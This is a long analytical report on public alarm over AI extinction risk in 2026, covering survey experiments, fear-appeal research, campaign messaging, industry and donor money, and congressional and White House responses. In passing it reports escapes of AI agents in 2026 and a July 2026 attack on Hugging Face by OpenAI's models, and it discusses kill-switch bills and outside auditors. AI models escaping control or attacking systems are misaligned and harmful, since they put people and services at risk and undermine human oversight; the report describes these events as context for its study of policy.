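The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if taken literally, because the catastrophe was the end of humanity.

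The only evidence of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which fell just short of significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Weighted equally, the two results average to a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. So the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect in individuals, but they can't exclude a very small one. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

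#### Newsrooms and parliaments

A person can start worrying about extinction and still worry about deepfakes. But a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose between issues, as does a newspaper with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget. The distraction hypothesis could therefore be true for institutions even if it is false for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

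*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what critics must show to argue, for example, that talk of extinction distracts institutions by increasing hype and investment. They must show that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the extra hype took attention away from present harms. Critics often establish the first step and assume the other two.

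The counts by Allaham and colleagues are some evidence that warnings about extinction did not distract newsrooms from present harms. Those harms dominated the coverage of AI's dangers in 2022 to 2024, even though the period included the open letter and the extinction statement. But nobody knows how many more articles about bias there would have been without those warnings. To look for distraction in parliaments, researchers could count the hours of hearings on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning. The September 2026 warning would be a good test because it was sudden and large, and most committees must already have set their schedules for that autumn.

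### What a longer argument does

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of an event that lasted about an hour, compared with the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

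In the survey, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the shift look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Of the 35 people who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

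Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Before the talk, estimates didn't clearly differ by familiarity with the subject, so the talk seems to have created the difference between the groups. But ten experts are far too few to show that expertise protects people from persuasion.

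The audience was very unusual. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are presumably more willing than most to believe it. There was also no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt awkward about saying in a speaker's own survey that he hadn't convinced them, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

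The talk and the headlines each raised answers by 6 or 7% of the scale's full range. The similarity is partly coincidence, since the questions and the people differed so much. But it suggests that one exposure, whether short or long, produces a modest increase in most audiences rather than a complete change of view.

Neither study followed people for even a week. The Dutch panel followed people for months and found no effect of coverage on their opinions. These results are consistent if a frightening message raises concern only briefly, or if ordinary newspaper reading gives people too little exposure to change their opinions. *Negativity drives online news consumption* notes that most people spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined. Repeating the headline experiment with a second survey a month later would distinguish these explanations and give the first real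 estimate of how quickly fear of AI fades.

### From fear to action

Someone can become more worried about AI and do nothing about it. Psychologists have studied this gap between worry and action for decades through fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people to act by describing what will happen if they don't.

Frightening messages do change what people think and do, on average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message moved further in that direction than about 61% of the people who didn't see one. That effect is modest but useful for a public health campaign. The messages worked better when they recommended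 doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change of habits. If the same is true for AI, frightening messages should be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to become activists.

Frightening messages work better when people have a sense of efficacy, meaning they believe they can do something and that it will help. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behavior most. Strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject or resenting the message.

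Researchers disagree about what happens when efficacy is missing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without any statement about efficacy were weaker but didn't backfire. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found that threats had an effect only when efficacy was high. *Reactions to threatening health messages* adds that when efficacy was low, the effect in that analysis was negative and almost statistically significant. The analyses differ mainly in which studies they included. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured actual behavior, which left six. Tannenbaum and colleagues had a far larger pool, but it included many studies of attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. AI campaigns aim to change behavior, so the stricter analysis is more relevant to them, though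 it has much less data.

"Efficacy" also combines two beliefs, that the recommended action works and that one can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated them across 158 comparisons. Fear appeals that told people the action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). This isn't a fully independent check on the 2015 analysis, since Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies.

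The finding is a problem for anyone warning about extinction. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer. Writing to a senator about AI is easy too, but a citizen has little reason to believe that the letter will prevent a catastrophe. Forlini's complaint that Coxon's thread didn't tell people what to do is in effect about efficacy. Coxon did mention a possible temporary ban, but governments, not individual readers, would have to impose it.

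Health messages also made up 80% of the studies. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social problems. An effect of 0.06 would put the average person who saw the message ahead of just 52% of those who didn't. That figure comes from only 11 comparisons, so it is uncertain. But AI risk resembles those problems more than it resembles cancer, because nobody can remove the danger just by changing their own behavior. Warnings about AI may therefore move people less than warnings about smoking do.

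### Extinction, jobs or children

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI disagree over which danger to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the article is openly a guide to mobilizing people. That is a reason for care, since the results support the strategy they propose. But they aren't trying to play down extinction. They believe the danger is real, describe themselves as people whom early warnings of mortal danger moved to act, and conclude that most of the public is different. (They also put public concern about losing control of AI at a steady 60% or so, which is hard to square with the steep fall that the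 foundation reported.)

They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress implausible, and they struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The first reason is the weakest. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. Of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues examined, 89 used messages that mentioned death, and none of the theory's three predictions about such messages held up. This means we can't assume that people will shut out talk of extinction. It doesn't prove that they will listen calmly, because the predictions concerned matters like delayed effects and behavior that boosts self-esteem.

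The third reason is stronger. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, even after the open letter and the extinction statement. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A parent can imagine that much more easily than a takeover by superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues also consider a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which stirred public concern about nuclear war. They answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, the escapes of AI agents in 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test.

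Soares takes the opposite approach, as the title of his book makes clear. One argument for saying "extinction" plainly is that people ask for solutions to the problem they have heard about. A campaign about children may lead people to demand age checks on chatbots, and a campaign about jobs may lead them to demand retraining. Neither would stop a company from building a system it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI as a whole matter more to voters, who would then demand broader rules. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi offer only limited support for that kind of spillover. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about present harms a little in one experiment and not reliably in another. If concern spreads just as weakly in the other direction, a successful campaign about jobs would leave most people about as worried about extinction as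 before.

Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about jobs only because that message tests better risk losing people's trust once people find out. They don't run that risk if they are sincerely worried about both.

Coxon's warning about extinction in September 2026 got 169 million views on X, although extinction was supposedly the weakest theme in the message test. Both results can be right because they measure different things. In a message test, everyone reads what they are given and reports how it affects them. On X, a post can spread because it shocks people, and most of them may then do nothing. Coxon was also a former insider whose colleagues backed him publicly, and a test message can't reproduce that. So extinction could be the better theme for getting attention and jobs the better one for getting people to act. Checking this would require counting how many people joined a group,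 gave money or contacted a politician after the September warning, and comparing that with a campaign about jobs that reached as many people.

### Harm to frightened people, and by them

Even a true warning can distress the people who hear it. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* cites studies of news in general, in which negative news made people sadder, angrier, more stressed and more anxious, while neutral and positive news did not. Some distress about AI may be worth causing if it leads people to reduce the danger, as distress over a medical diagnosis can, but it is harder to justify if they can't act on the warning.

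A message that presents a strong threat and offers no way out is most likely to produce fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will matter. The research on efficacy supports this only indirectly. Witte and Allen found defensive reactions such as avoidance, but people who avoid a subject haven't necessarily given up hope. In the analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín, fear appeals that described the recommended action as difficult had an average effect of only 0.09, which could easily be zero. Telling people that the action is difficult therefore seems to cancel most of the effect of fear, though there were only ten such comparisons. Fatalism would also dampen public alarm, because people who have given up don't sign letters or call politicians, even though a poll could still record them as very concerned.

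Frightened people may also harm others. The obvious possible example is the 2026 attack at Sam Altman's home. It happened while many people were alarmed about AI, but that doesn't establish the attacker's motive. Only evidence that police or a court have established can do that. Even if fear of AI were proven to be the motive, one crime wouldn't show that warnings make violence more common.

Attacks are so rare that a handful of cases can't show whether more alarm leads to more violence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 50 million alarmed people carried out an attack each year. If another 50 million people became alarmed, there would be one extra attack a year on average, but a 37% chance of none in a given year. Dated records of threats against AI companies and their staff would be a better test, because threats are more common than attacks and a change in their number would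 be easier to detect.

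## Who gains from the alarm, and is it manufactured?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, thought the fears spreading in September 2026 were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Some critics go further and say the alarm is deliberately manufactured, but they disagree about who is behind it. Some suspect the AI labs, which may talk about doom to make their products sound powerful or to bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others suspect that rich donors are paying for a campaign against the industry, which would make the labs victims of the alarm.

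Calling the alarm "manufactured" implies that there would be much less of it without its promoters, and usually also that they don't believe in it themselves. Promotion alone doesn't show either, since people promote almost every cause that succeeds, and most availability entrepreneurs believe what they say.

### Fear as advertising

In December 1953, American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies instead talk about enormous future harms, which makes present ones such as discrimination look small and implies that only the companies can control the technology. Kayser-Bril gives the example of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the words of the extinction statement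 and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

Ball thinks the talk of danger also flatters the people who build AI, by suggesting that only geniuses could make something so terrible. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* noted in 2023 that such warnings kept Elon Musk and the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the news as visionaries. But none of these critics quite accuses anyone of lying. New Lines Magazine allows that both men may have believed their warnings, Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they planned it in secret.

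A reputation for worrying about AI risk has commercial value. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond well to such practices too.

However, the labs didn't invent the warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about AI, in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. A company can still use a belief to sell its products, even if the belief came before the marketing.

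Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe, and sees the contrast with the AI industry as a sign of how radical the AI strategy is. The contrast could equally be a reason to doubt that there is a strategy, because if frightening people about a product were a good way to sell it, some other industry would probably have done it too.

The marketing account also fits badly with what happened in the autumn. In September Axios described the labs as "in full panic" over public opinion and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. By late October lawmakers saw AI leaders as a growing political liability, as Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs*. If the alarm was marketing that had worked too well, one would expect the labs to change the subject. Instead, on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic,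 OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI or human control of it, within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe this as begging. These calls make more sense as appeals to Congress than as a way to attract customers.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how this can happen with help from people who don't stand to profit. Baptists supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public case for laws that profited the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists were insincere or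 wrong about drink.

In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the labs are the bootleggers, although someone like Amodei could be both. Sacks calls Amodei's proposals of November 2026 obvious regulatory capture, because they would impose fixed costs that only big labs can absorb. If complying with a law cost every company $20 million a year (an invented figure), a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half.

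This argument depends on whether the law covers the startup. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill classed a model as a frontier system if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $2.5 million in eight years, and a rule meant for the leading companies would apply to fairly ordinary ones. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time.

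Safety advocates disliked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic promised changes after the backlash, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put months-old proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company shows Congress what it is asking for when it circulates a bill.

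Sacks and Hashim could both be right. Regulatory capture would produce a bill that burdens startups and is lenient toward the company that drafted it, so the draft is the best evidence for this accusation. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic stirred up fear to get such a bill, because public fear of extinction makes a mild bill harder to defend, as Anthropic found out within days. But fear might also help a company get a mild law passed before Congress agrees on a strict one, and Hashim worries that the draft could forestall stronger rules.

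OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with a plan to get strict rules. It publicly opposed SB-1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-wrote OpenAI's November 30 appeal for shared limits, but he and his wife are among the biggest donors to a political network that wants light regulation. The labs clearly want a say in whatever rules come, but that is very different from having created the fear in order to get rules. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no new law.

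Sacks in effect proposed a test of the labs' sincerity when he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Anthropic has done a little of this by delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushing back its release schedule. But Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern has not been enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't show how much the company would give up if the danger and its business really conflicted.

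### Grants, videos and message tests

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, sees the alarm as a campaign that a few billionaires paid for. Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024, published in Techdirt, puts the funding at $1.6 billion. The money came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most efficient ways to do good, and it supported hundreds of organizations. About 90% of it came from two sources. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave about $780 million, and $665 million came from a gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

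Some of this money paid for persuasion. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, another channel, which discussed with its funder how to lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole". But these two grants are less than 1% of the $1.6 billion. The total covers AI safety groups in general, including those that do technical research, and groups that received large gifts may not have spent them.

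Weiss-Blatt's account also suggests that funding alone doesn't guarantee alarm. It describes the panic as peaking and then falling during 2024, when the funding was already in place. It ends with the veto of SB-1047, a bill the funded groups had supported. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction was at its lowest in December 2024.

Critics disagree about who gained from the alarm. Weiss-Blatt thinks campaigners got the European Union to extend its AI Act to general-purpose systems, and that alarm made the Act's rules excessive. Kayser-Bril, looking at the same law, thinks alarm helped companies escape the rules they feared. This disagreement makes it hard to infer who planned the alarm from who benefited.

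Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, makes a narrower complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He cites a British group's study in which messages about warfare and the environment did better than those about extinction. A campaigner who switches from extinction to electricity bills after reading such a study has learned only what persuades voters, so the new emphasis isn't evidence about AI's effect on bills. But testing a message doesn't make it false, and health agencies also test their messages about vaccines.

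Ng also says that oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power, and that its slower growth led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. If he is right, businesses have profited from fear of a competitor's product. That supports the part of the capture argument about big labs calling freely downloadable models dangerous, but not the idea that labs profit from fear of their own models.

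### The money against regulation

People who expect to make money from AI have an obvious interest in keeping the public calm. Leading the Future, the network that Brockman supports, is made up of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), describes the network's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

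A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. So AI money paid for both sides of the argument:

| Money | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist funding, by Weiss-Blatt's count | $1.6 billion | AI safety groups up to 2024, including research |
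| Leading the Future's starting fund | About $100 million | Electing opponents of strict rules |
| Both networks' spending on congressional races | $79 million | The 2026 elections |
| Public First's spending for Alex Bores | About $15 million | One primary in New York |
| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | Over $8.1 million | The same primary |

The sums overlap and cover different periods, so they don't show which side has more money overall. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost that primary although his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future also gained little from its $8.1 million.

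The industry did no better in the November elections. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. About $170 million of the total came from crypto. Election results are an imprecise measure of persuasion, because Democrats won control of Congress and many Republicans would have lost anyway. But if money could manufacture public opinion about AI at will, the industry should have been able to reassure the public at least somewhat.

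Politicians can gain by raising alarm about AI or by playing it down. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", which got him quoted and did him no harm. A candidate who plays down the danger can hope to get money from Leading the Future, or at least to avoid being its next target. News outlets profit from frightening headlines, but also from enthusiastic ones. New Lines Magazine cites a study in which more than half of British articles about AI focused on new industry products and 12% mentioned Musk. Critics of the panic also have financial interests, such as newsletters or investments in AI companies.

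### What a motive can show

If almost everybody in the argument gains from their own position, pointing this out can't tell us who is right. It can tell us how much weight to give somebody's word. The rule for updating on a warning is

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A company that profits from warnings might issue one with a probability of 90% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. Its warning should move the reader only from 10% to about 11%. An employee who would lose money and friends by speaking out might do so with a probability of 40% if the danger is real and 5% if it isn't. That warning should move the reader to about 47%. (All these numbers are invented.)

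Because Anthropic profits from calling AI dangerous, its warning is very weak evidence of the risk, but the warning doesn't lower the estimate of that risk. Treating Anthropic's motive as evidence that AI is safe is a mistake, as is concluding that AI is dangerous because Andreessen profits from calling it safe.

Coxon is closer to the employee, since he left before his shares vested. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right.

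Motives for raising the alarm matter most when nobody else can check the claims. Axios notes that labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so their warnings are often about progress that outsiders have to take on trust. Motives matter much less for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened regardless of who benefits from talking about it.

They also matter when deciding who should write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about and has told investors of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wants regulators who can impose penalties, not an industry that polices itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers share Sacks's suspicion of the labs but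 reach the opposite conclusion about government, so that suspicion alone doesn't settle what government should do.

### The post that outran the campaigns

Campaigners certainly promoted much of the alarm, and even Coxon's thread had help at its launch. But they had also promoted earlier warnings, including the open letters of 2023. Money could explain why Coxon's thread spread so much further than Mrinank Sharma's letter only if funding or coordination rose enormously between February and September, and nobody has shown that either did.

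A professional campaign would probably have chosen a theme that tested better with audiences than extinction. Anthropic is also very unlikely to have wanted a post that accused it of gambling with people's lives.

Money may have had a slower effect, by supporting people who could explain the subject to reporters and legislators once the public took an interest. Researchers could check how much it mattered at the start by comparing grant records with the accounts that shared Coxon's thread in its first hour. If most of those accounts belonged to people whose jobs depend on AI safety donors, the donors would be partly responsible for the thread's early spread. The critics would then need to run the same check on Sharma's letter. If the same accounts also shared the letter, their help can't explain why the two fared differently.

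## What has alarm done to AI law and policy?

Three months after Jacob Coxon's warning, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. But six companies had signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, and members of Congress had written bills stricter than almost anything they had considered before. Whether this is a large response depends on how governments usually react to a scare.

### How scares become laws

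The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognized problem, a worked-out proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. During this "policy window", officials usually adopt a solution that somebody has been promoting for years, sometimes for a different problem, rather than invent one. The theory therefore predicts that a law will pass quickly if a bill is ready and probably won't pass otherwise, and that the law will be about as good as that bill. A window can also close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little.

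In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines focusing events as sudden, rare events that cause harm or signal greater harm to come, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Birkland also found that earthquakes advanced new policy more than hurricanes did, because a community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits his definition well. Coxon's resignation fits it less well, since it was a warning and nobody had been harmed.

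Moshe Maor's work on disproportionate policy response concerns the quality of policy more than its speed. A response is disproportionate if its costs are out of balance with its benefits, whether officials overreact or underreact. Maor calls an overreaction sustained by positive feedback a "policy bubble". He also argues that politicians sometimes overreact or underreact deliberately, because a dramatic gesture or a show of calm suits them. His theory suggests that laws written in a hurry will often be disproportionate, but it doesn't predict whether they will do too much or too little.

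### What the wave of 2023 left behind

On May 16, 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI, but none of these efforts led to a law.

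The White House acted faster. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, though the legislation never came. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The executive order, which President Biden signed on October 30, required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

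Much of this was gone within 15 months. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and include a way to shut them down, and made the developers liable for catastrophes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, helped draft the bill, and that people regarded it as a prototype for national legislation. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris.

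Some safety efforts survived in a changed form. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and exactly a year after it he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The American AI Safety Institute, which dates from November 2023, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

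Alarm probably caused some of these measures but not others. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so the alarm of 2023 could have influenced only its later additions. The Biden administration had published a blueprint on AI and civil rights in October 2022, so it might well have issued some kind of order without the alarm. The Bletchley summit and the reporting rule for large training runs have no such obvious forerunner. Even for these, the effect of alarm is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, which would have made governments interested in AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

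### What followed September 2026

Politicians reacted to Coxon within two days, but several were restating positions they already held. Axios notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill for a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, which Hawley called "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (spring 2026). Ted Cruz is a better example of a change in position. He had been one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for beating China to advanced AI, and now said that the technology needed guardrails.

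Cruz was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes Coxon's resignation as the bill's main motivation, citing the news site Semafor. But the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), makes a weaker claim. It calls the bill "in-the-works" and reports that labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft less than two days after Coxon posted. The senators had probably started before he resigned, and his warning gave them a reason to hurry.

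Congress did not move fast enough. On September 9, Gold quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying, "The AI policy window is open, for now." A week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the midterm elections as essentially shut. Senator John Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill before the elections would be impossible. He planned to ask the Senate to approve, without a formal vote, a bill for an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill or on the ones from Sanders and Hawley. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards.

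Congress had plenty of bills but, in Kingdon's terms, lacked political agreement. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, before the September alarm, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) notes that Trump still opposed regulation. The bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune later went on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. Committees were also fighting over who should lead, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026).

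#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump hosted AI executives and published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also signed a binding executive order that day, but its main effect was to change the government's preferred name for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

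The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In Kingdon's terms, the accord could also make binding rules less likely, if officials come to feel that the auditors have taken care of the problem.

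The administration had already acted more forcefully over the summer, when it abruptly restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of possible security risks, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), an article that Representative Ted Lieu's office republished. So the strongest American intervention of the year came before the largest wave of public alarm, and without a new law.

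#### Proposals, declarations and laws

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay went much further than the accord. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

Two bills with similar ideas appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Don Beyer,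 one of its sponsors, had said the day after Coxon's post that he hoped such warnings would move his colleagues to act.

SAFE would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

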